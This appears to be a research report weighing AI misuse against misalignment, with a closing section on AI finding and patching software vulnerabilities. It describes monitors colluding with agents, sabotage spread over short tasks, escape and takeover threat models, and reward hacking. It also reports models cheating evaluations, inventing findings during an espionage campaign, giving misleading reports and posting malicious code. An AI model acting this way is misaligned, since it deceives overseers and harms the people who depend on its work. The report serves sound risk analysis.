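In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a powerful technology like electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to build products around it and change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories, and the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to become clear.

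Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for predicting it in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before they trust AI with major ones, so an agent that ignores rules or takes instructions too literally would fail before it was given major tasks. If they are right, unreliability protects against accidents and misalignment by keeping agents out of positions where they could do the most harm.

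Misusers don't need an employer's approval, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about them. They think it is impossible to build a model that nobody can misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. They conclude that the main defences should be downstream of the model, at the points where attackers try to do harm. For biological weapons, this means controlling access to materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

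Defenders can also use AI. Software developers can search their own programs for flaws and fix them before attackers find them, and they have better access to those programs than outsiders do. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could use these tools for free, yet the tools became a core part of defence.

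Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled that out. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy matter far more than sudden catastrophes. However, they exclude military AI from their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to Martin's biggest worry.

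Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, reaches similar conclusions about cyberattacks in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), an essay written in a personal capacity. He thinks AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in the end. Much software is insecure because companies would rather spend programmers' time on new features than on fixing bugs. Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX is an exception. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and almost none remain. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies will be able to do both. A hospital that can't afford security staff could also have AI agents install its updates and watch its network around the clock.

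Barak is less sure about biology. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, which helps explain why biological attacks are so rare. But he thinks many people may be able to get the materials and equipment, so a lack of information could be the main thing stopping them. He sees limiting what models will answer as a way to "buy time" for better defences, such as early detection of outbreaks, rapid vaccines and DNA screening.

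Barak also sees a reason to worry less about misalignment, because he thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures stay related to the task they were given. A model might satisfy the letter of a request but not its purpose, or break an obvious rule to finish the task. It doesn't usually pretend to work on the task while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal. He doesn't think this is because models can't plan, since an OpenAI model recently disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to more than 45,000 words.

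If misalignment is bounded, people can have AI systems check one another. Suppose each monitor catches half of an agent's violations. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, three monitors together catch 87.5% of violations and seven catch 99%. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all collude with the agent, and it helps less if they share blind spots.

Barak doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or claim to have shown that it is the main kind in current models. He accepts that misalignment may not stay bounded as models improve, and that even bounded failures could be extremely harmful in high-stakes work, such as building the next generation of AI. If the arrival of AGI goes badly, his best guess is a "hot mess" of several smaller problems that combine, as they did before the First World War. He thinks misuse is partly containable, and he doesn't expect a terrorist or a rogue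 AI to be the sole cause of a disaster.

### Rare but extreme attacks

Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. Companies improved their email filters over decades of fraud, but a society can't learn the same way from an attack that kills millions. Amodei adds that a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people very quickly. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill on that scale, and is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with them. His view of cyberattacks is fairly close to Barak's, and they disagree more about biology.

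Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that downstream defences also help prevent attacks. If every attacker has to obtain the same kind of material, a check at that point can stop most of them, however many there are. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups try to cause a catastrophe each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly risk is about 1%. If AI leads ten times as many groups to try and triples each one's chance, the risk rises to 26%. A check that stops 97% of attempts would bring it back below 1%, so a good enough check could offset even a large increase in danger.

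The existing checks are much weaker than that. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order that included the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he supports mandatory screening, but he thinks it should complement safeguards on AI models rather than replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for relying mainly on downstream defences is a good argument for building those defences, but it offers little reassurance until they are built.

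### Delays before defences spread

Slow adoption makes organisations less likely to trust AI too soon, but it leaves them more exposed if they need AI to defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to slowly change an organisation before using AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, not on slow adoption.

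They expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often have weak defences. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved. Barak also thinks attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders. Even if he is right that defenders will eventually have the advantage, several bad years could come first.

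Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when an easy means of destruction appears and closes when affordable protection becomes available. Misuse could therefore be containable in the long run and still cause a catastrophe before the protection arrives. Politics may lengthen the delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government has done little to build resilience because it is bad at ordinary policymaking.

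### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't then watch how people use it or withdraw it. Anthropic runs separate filters that block answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says they make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Filters like these don't prevent misuse of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

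Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. They conclude that restrictions can provide only months of delay, and that governments trying to preserve the restrictions would have to keep adding new ones, such as licences for new models. A defence that relies on restricting models could also fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train them. Barak agrees that limits on models will weaken over time, but thinks the delay is valuable if defenders use it.

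A lead of a few months could be worth more than it sounds, because defenders would get it each time models became more capable. They could use the newest model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. The benefit would be much smaller in biology, where building better defences takes years.

Developers of closed models can also detect misuse. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying is much less attractive if it could expose the whole plan. Detection can stop people whom punishment wouldn't deter as well, if someone acts on the warning, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who uses an open-weight model privately.

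Restricting the best models to governments and a few companies could also make it easier for one of them to seize or abuse power, which is the misuse Amodei fears more. Bostrom's proposal for constant surveillance has the same problem. In one of Martin's scenarios, a surveillance state begins as a temporary defence against terrorism and rogue AI and becomes permanent. People who put misuse first therefore disagree about remedies, depending on whether they fear small groups or powerful ones more.

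### Where they disagree about the facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could help answer:

- How many people want to cause mass death and are held back mainly by a lack of skill. Amodei suspects that there are many, but the rarity of past attacks doesn't settle it, because those people would have failed or never tried.
- How much AI helps with the practical work of a biological attack. If materials, equipment and hands-on skill are the main obstacles, better information adds little.
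- Whether defenders can fix flaws in software as fast as attackers can exploit them, especially in hospitals and other places with few security staff.
- Whether checks on materials and DNA orders can stop nearly every attempt, and how soon they could be in place.
- How far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, and whether defenders make use of the gap.
- Whether organisations, including armies, will wait until agents are reliable before giving them important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect civilian ones to, partly because regulators and customers punish failure.
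- Whether misalignment stays bounded as AI systems become more capable. Both views put people first, and that ordering is much harder to defend if AI systems begin to pursue hidden goals of their own.

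## Three views that look beyond misuse: misalignment, a false distinction, and gradual erosion

People who rank misuse first assume that a misaligned AI system can do little harm while it still needs supervision. Some researchers doubt this, others question whether misuse and misalignment are separate dangers, and still others expect many smaller harms to add up to a catastrophe that no person or AI system intended.

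### Misalignment without long plans

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers. Its *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why better AI makes misalignment more dangerous. Each reason also helps explain why the danger is lower while agents are unreliable.

1. More capable models can do more of their reasoning where people can't read it. This makes them more likely to become egregiously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them.
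2. Companies give capable systems more work and more access, and check less of what they do.
3. Capable systems can do more with any opportunity they get. They could sabotage their assigned work, escape the company's control or, having escaped, take over. Takeover would be hard even if escape were easy, because the system would have to outcompete humanity.

Redwood Research roughly estimates that, if companies take no special precautions against hidden misalignment, AI systems that make AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The estimate is 5% for systems that make research ten times as fast and 25% for systems just able to do all of it without people. These are guesses, but the hundredfold rise implies that most of the danger comes as agents become dependable. The threefold speedup may be close if AI really is doubling the pace of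 progress at Anthropic, as the redacted METR study suggested.

Redwood Research also expects egregious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, at least if models stop reasoning in readable text. There could then be a period when agents are both misaligned and unreliable. The easiest way for such agents to cause harm would be to sabotage their assigned work, for example by slowly weakening a company's computer security, because they could do it one short task at a time.

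Suppose a company's agents complete a million short coding tasks a day, and in one task per 1,000, an agent leaves a weakness because fixing it would have lowered its score. Reviewers who catch 99% of these 1,000 daily weaknesses still miss ten. No agent has to plan beyond its own task. Accidental mistakes would leave weaknesses too, but a habit that every copy shares skews all their work in the same direction. The repetition also gives investigators plenty of examples to study, so the danger is greatest where people wouldn't recognise the harm even if they were looking at it.

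Safety research is one such place. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of these tasks is deciding what to measure. Researchers can't safely test an advanced system in situations where it could do serious harm, so they have to study stand-ins such as honesty. If an AI assistant chooses a poor stand-in, people may approve a successor based on it.

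An agent can pass its faults to a successor without intending to. If it helps write the tests that decide when the next model gets a reward, and those tests accept answers that only look finished, the next model will learn to produce such answers. There is some evidence that faults also spread between systems that work side by side. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often gave extremely misleading reports on very hard tasks, and sometimes got a key point wrong, apparently because another AI's output had misled them. That account rests mostly on one person's experience with models that newer ones have since replaced.

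The other reason for concern is that agents' limited ability protects people only until it improves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it said the evidence could still support the older rating.

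Paul Christiano expects the protection to disappear much faster than that. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

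In *personal statement on joining the openai board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that developers train agents by rewarding them for high scores, and that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that are correlated with reward. He expects AI to automate AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Six months after that, algorithms could have improved more than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He thinks the result would be superintelligence, and that people would permanently lose control of it unless alignment had become much more robust.

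In September he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the one-year risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The two statements are compatible, since 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. He also said there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

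Christiano's warning is therefore mostly about how soon agents could become reliable. It gives little reason to think that they could take over before then. But the training that worries him is already in use, so companies could have misaligned systems doing their research when the dangerous period begins.

Supervision might be enough until then. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing systems less intelligent than people "should not be that hard", because a person can read the record of what a system did, judge whether it was acceptable and correct any problem. The evidence of misconduct may also look worse than it is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, points out that many of the most worrying examples come from experiments that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour.

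One reply is that a jagged model may run a project badly and still write a proof or a program that few people can check, so it isn't simply less intelligent than its supervisor. A comment under *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* adds that developers have been surprised by coding models that exploit flaws in their training tests, and by models that recognise evaluations, which makes good behaviour during evaluations less informative. Some of the evidence was not staged to provoke misconduct, including Christiano's main example, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site during a British government test. The case for supervision is convincing for short tasks with results that people can read, and much weaker for safety research or for large amounts of code that nobody reads.

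### Whether misuse and misalignment are different dangers

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk meant as a provocation, Richard Ngo (2024) argued against dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. His reason was that people will misuse an agent by giving it a goal to pursue on its own, rather than by operating it as they would a tool. After that, the agent's behaviour would look much the same as if it had chosen the goal itself.

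Many of the defences would be the same too. A company that monitors its users for malicious requests needs many of the same tools to monitor its agents. Looking for a hidden trigger planted in a model is similar to looking for conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behaviour. An AI system that sends another a message that makes it misbehave poses a similar technical problem to a person who tricks a model into ignoring its rules.

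Ngo thinks governments should pay more attention to who is involved. Terrorists with a biological weapon are a reason to restrict open models. A state attacker will have capable AI anyway, and open models might mainly help the defence. A misaligned system on a single rented server is also a different problem from one that an army uses widely. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. He thinks defenders usually won't need to know whether people or machines are in charge of it.

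Grace (2020) had already found the usual categories unhelpful for specific scenarios in *Misalignment and misuse*. In one scenario she considers likely, AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. This doesn't require anyone to leave an agent unsupervised, so the scenario is equally hard to classify whether or not agents are reliable.

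Ngo's main argument depends on agents that can act alone. It holds for a search whose results are easy to check, because a person can give one instruction and come back for the results. It doesn't hold for a long chain of steps, which an unreliable agent can finish only with a person's help, because a misaligned system would first have to find that help. A person who misuses an agent may have to stay involved for months, during which others can deter, trace or arrest them. Misuse and misalignment therefore differ in much more than the first instruction, especially on long projects that unreliable agents can't finish alone.

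However, an AI-led attempt that needed helpers would be a coalition in Ngo's sense. Christiano thinks an AI system that resisted control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that if a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the cause was AI or officials and companies abusing it. Ngo's term would suit that situation well, but it would still matter whether people or the AI system were in charge, because arresting the people would stop a human plot, while an AI system might only lose its helpers.

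The best reason to keep the distinction is that a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a dictator can't use AI to dominate a country unless the AI reliably does what the dictator wants. Alignment would reduce the risk of takeover by AI but give more power to whoever controls the AI. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

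In Ngo's defence, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves say that some approaches to alignment need not increase misuse. They also recommend control methods and good governance, which resemble the shared defences Ngo has in mind. Their argument is about AI that surpasses people at virtually everything, though they think a milder version may apply to current systems. The trade-off between alignment and preventing misuse should be weaker still with unreliable agents. A person who can easily check an agent's work can discard the attempts in which it disobeyed, so the agent needs to obey only some of the time.

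It seems reasonable, then, to use the same tools to detect and stop both misuse and misalignment, but to keep the two categories when asking about causes. The cause matters because punishment can deter a person, while a misaligned model needs different training. Asking whether misuse outweighs misalignment also makes more sense while agents are unreliable than it would if they could do anything people asked of them.

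### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Misuse and misalignment both suggest a culprit and a moment of attack. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks of an existential catastrophe from AI. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from a series of less severe disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

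Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have ruined public debate, and surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information riot. AI errors that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communications, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any one of these problems might have been manageable if society had been in better condition.

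Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could spread, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and most countries did recover from the pandemic. A collapse that people could recover from might still meet this report's definition of a catastrophe.

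*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence gradually, without a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national output as pay, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them, as in some oil states that don't rely on taxing their citizens. People might still vote but have little influence over what happened.

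This could happen even if no AI system sought power, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't. One institution might also be unable to make up for another's failure. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their job, citizens would depend on the state just when it no longer depended on their taxes.

Much of this story assumes AI that can replace people dependably, but some parts need only a society that relies on flawed tools.

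| Step | Does it need dependable AI? |
|---|---|
| Most workers lose their wages and bargaining power | Yes. Unreliable agents leave work for people who check and repair, though perhaps for fewer of them |
| Governments stop needing citizens' taxes | Yes, because it follows from the loss of wages |
| Governments replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders | Mostly, because failures in these jobs are costly |
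| Companies and students stop investing in skills that AI may take over | No. They only have to expect AI to take over |
| AI provides much of people's entertainment, advice and companionship | No. It spreads because it is cheap and personal, even where people do it better |
| Politicians rely on AI to draft and explain laws | No. They only have to trust it |
| Deepfakes, fraud and surveillance destroy trust | No. People can cause this with imperfect tools |
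| AI errors spread between connected services | No. Unreliability makes this more likely |

Unreliability therefore weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than Kasirzadeh's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly lists the AI competence behind gradual loss of control as "variable", although its worked example begins with AI capable enough to displace workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. A permanent loss requires that people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it.

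As long as AI needs people to correct it, people can push back by striking, quitting or refusing to cooperate. They could lose this power if too few of them still had the skills to work without AI. A decline in investment in these skills is therefore especially worrying when agents are unreliable, because people need the same skills to catch the agents' mistakes.

Advice alone can also reduce what people are able to do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI that can only send messages. It measures disempowerment as the value the person could have obtained without the AI, minus the value they can expect after interacting with it, both judged by their original goals. Under the model's assumptions, as the AI's influence grows, the person can obtain less by ignoring its messages, even if their goals never change. The model shows how such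 a loss could happen, but not how often it does.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, including exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions that didn't reflect the user's values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, with severe potential for it in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

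In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them above average. The increase may partly reflect a change in who gave feedback. The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations, which is much smaller in scale than a population losing control of its institutions. But Sharma and colleagues point out that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more productive, work that doesn't reflect anyone's values could spread while agents still need supervision.

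Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. The scenarios from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes each problem worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over technology. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, so the future is more likely to branch or reverse than to get steadily worse.

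Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that people could limit AI, but expect the limits to be expensive, which would encourage companies to evade them and countries to abandon them. In Kasirzadeh's account, people also resist surveillance, but governments respond by expanding it. These replies are fairly good if AI is much more productive than people. Jedlička's objection is stronger if agents are unreliable, because keeping people in charge then costs less and failures give opponents of AI evidence to cite. The objection is only partly reassuring, since a violent conflict over AI could also be a catastrophe.

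### What each view would expect to observe

If misalignment is the main danger even now, agents should cheat most where checks are poor, and in ways that raise their scores. Better models might cheat less on tests they recognise but improve less elsewhere. Investigators should also find some faults that came from an earlier model's code, data or evaluations. It would count against this view if cheating in ordinary use fell steadily as models improved, or if errors had no consistent direction.

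If Ngo is right, investigators will increasingly find cases in which they can't tell whether a person or an AI system was directing events, and monitoring designed for malicious users will also catch misbehaving agents. If unreliability keeps misuse and misalignment distinct, investigators should instead find that people intervened repeatedly in cases of serious misuse. The time between interventions would be useful to track, because the distinction weakens as that time grows.

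To track gradual erosion, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws become. If agents stay unreliable, the measures of culture and advice should change well before those of wages and tax revenue. In Kasirzadeh's version, each disruption would spread further and take longer to repair than the last. Jedlička would expect reversals, such as organisations bringing people back after AI fails or voters forcing governments to restrict it. A practical test is whether a hospital or a tax office can still do its work when its AI systems are switched off for a week.

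## Whether AI vulnerability discovery favours attackers

In computer security, an agent that usually fails can already be very useful to both attackers and defenders. The field also provides much of the best evidence on whether AI helps one side more than the other.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is a program or an input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a patch exists, named for the zero days developers have had to fix it.

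### Finding flaws

An agent looking for vulnerabilities can easily check each idea by trying it on its own copy of a program and seeing whether the program crashes. Failed attempts use few resources and alert nobody. Fuzzers, which are tools that test programs with random inputs, have worked this way for decades.

Google runs a fuzzer and an AI system, BigSleep, on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared their results from April to September 2026. BigSleep filed 441 bug reports and the fuzzer 316. After excluding duplicates, reports that led to no fix and bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, Groß counted 45 vulnerabilities found by BigSleep and 37 by the fuzzer. Only 25% of the reported bugs overlapped. Groß thought this method would miss some overlap, so he also tested whether each tool could have found what the other had reported since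 2023, and estimated an overlap of about 60%. By either estimate, each tool finds many flaws that the other misses.

Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to find nearly every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose an attacker's tools can find 20 flaws in a program, and the developers have a 90% chance of having already fixed each one. The chance that at least one is still open is 88%. If the developers had a 99% chance of having fixed each flaw, it would be 18%. This assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the side that searches first gains more.

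So far, defenders have often been able to search for vulnerabilities first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

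Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse these projects' code, and volunteers often maintain it. By May, reviewers from mostly outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the reported flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the rating implied.

Later figures need some caution. Anthropic now puts the share of findings that are real at 94.2%, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this covers only the roughly 17% of findings that outside firms had checked. KIberblick also cites an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. For curl, a widely used data transfer tool, hours of checking reduced five "confirmed" findings to one low-severity vulnerability.

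Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says Mythos is no better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, by a writer who has worked as a penetration tester (someone paid to attack organisations' systems), reviews the case for that view, including a paper in which cheaper models identified the same bugs. It considers the curl result real but not decisive, because Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. If Schneier is right, the danger is greater even though Anthropic's achievement is smaller, because keeping Mythos from the public would do little to keep the ability from attackers.

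### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. One researcher working with Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. It effectively halves HAWK's key strength in bits, and because each bit doubles an attacker's work, this makes HAWK far more than twice as easy to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so in this case the discovery helped defenders.

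In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which includes the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper presents a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break either standard, though they expect the attack to improve. NIST, the US standards agency, has said it remains confident in both standards.

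Cryptography that is already in use is more worrying. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports separate, unpublished discoveries that led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings. They may have to keep them secret for a long time, because replacing a cryptographic method across the world's computers can take years.

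### Carrying out a whole attack

A vulnerability only gives an attacker a way in. The attacker usually then has to find something valuable, gain access to it and avoid notice. Failure at any of these steps can stop the attack, whereas a search for vulnerabilities can still succeed after many failed attempts.

Agents are worse at completing a whole attack than at handling its separate stages. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found that agents could handle separate stages of an authorised test attack but often lost track of what they had learned when they moved to the next one (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). They also relied on outdated information and took plausible output as proof that an action had worked. In one benchmark, 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. An agent that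 got each of seven stages right 85% of the time would do about as well, so a low overall score doesn't require weakness at any particular stage.

This obstacle may not last. The review also covers a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best system it was compared with did so in 3. A gap this large suggests that much of the weakness comes from the software around the models, which developers can improve without waiting for a better model.

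Models have also improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, much as METR does for software work. In May 2026, it reported that this length was doubling every few months, that the doubling had become faster, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of them. Many of the 111 studies tested older models, so the review probably understates what the best agents can do now. However, AISI says its set of tasks is narrow, and it has found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

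Attackers also don't need an agent that can do everything. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic judged to be working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

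Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check Claude's findings. But some checks were very easy, since a false password fails as soon as someone tries it. Each attack also needed only a handful of human decisions, so a small team could run many at once. The case is good evidence that people can make an unreliable agent useful for espionage, but weaker evidence about sabotage, where attackers may not learn that something is wrong until they act.

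### Fixing flaws

Defenders have to repair the flaws they find, and a repair is harder to check than an exploit, which an attacker can test by running it. A good patch has to block every way of using the flaw, keep the rest of the program working and create no new vulnerability, and testing it against one known exploit can't show that it does all three.

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* describes the largest of the recent tests, in which Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recent vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability needed changes in several parts of the code. Their employer, the password-manager company 1Password, gives the results in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix,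 26% of patches fixed the flaw without side effects. Another 20% fixed it but wrongly changed something else the program did. The remaining 54% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The rate of clean fixes rose to 31% with carefully vetted guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect guidance.

Each attempt cost less than $3. If attempts were independent, ten would have a 95% chance of producing at least one clean fix, for under $30. But somebody would have to work out which of the ten were clean. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* quotes the researchers' argument that anyone who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one.

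The security company Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading. According to Wheeler's summary, it objected that some prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited running tests, and that the models used default reasoning settings instead of the highest. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it examined blocked the exploit supplied with the test, but accepted that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. Neither Trail of Bits nor 1Password is a neutral judge. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes its work with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and 1Password's researchers had criticised two of that project's patches.

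Three other tests help settle the argument. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, describes a Northwestern University test that checked AI patches against the tests maintainers had written for their own fixes. Wheeler describes PatchBench, which covers programs in C and C++. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, Team Atlanta repeated an earlier test with newer agents.

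| Test | Flaws | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 6, all complex | Flaw fixed, with no side effects | 26% |
| Trail of Bits' reply, in Wheeler | The same 6 | Supplied exploit blocked | 86% |
| Northwestern, in Pogorelec | 112 | Crash stopped | About 90% for the newest model |
| Northwestern, in Pogorelec | 112 | Maintainers' own tests passed | About 61% for the newest model |
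| PatchBench, in Wheeler | 213 | Flaw fixed and program still working | 59% for the best agent |
| Team Atlanta | 63 | Patch correct | About 71% for the best agents, up from 52% in 2025 |

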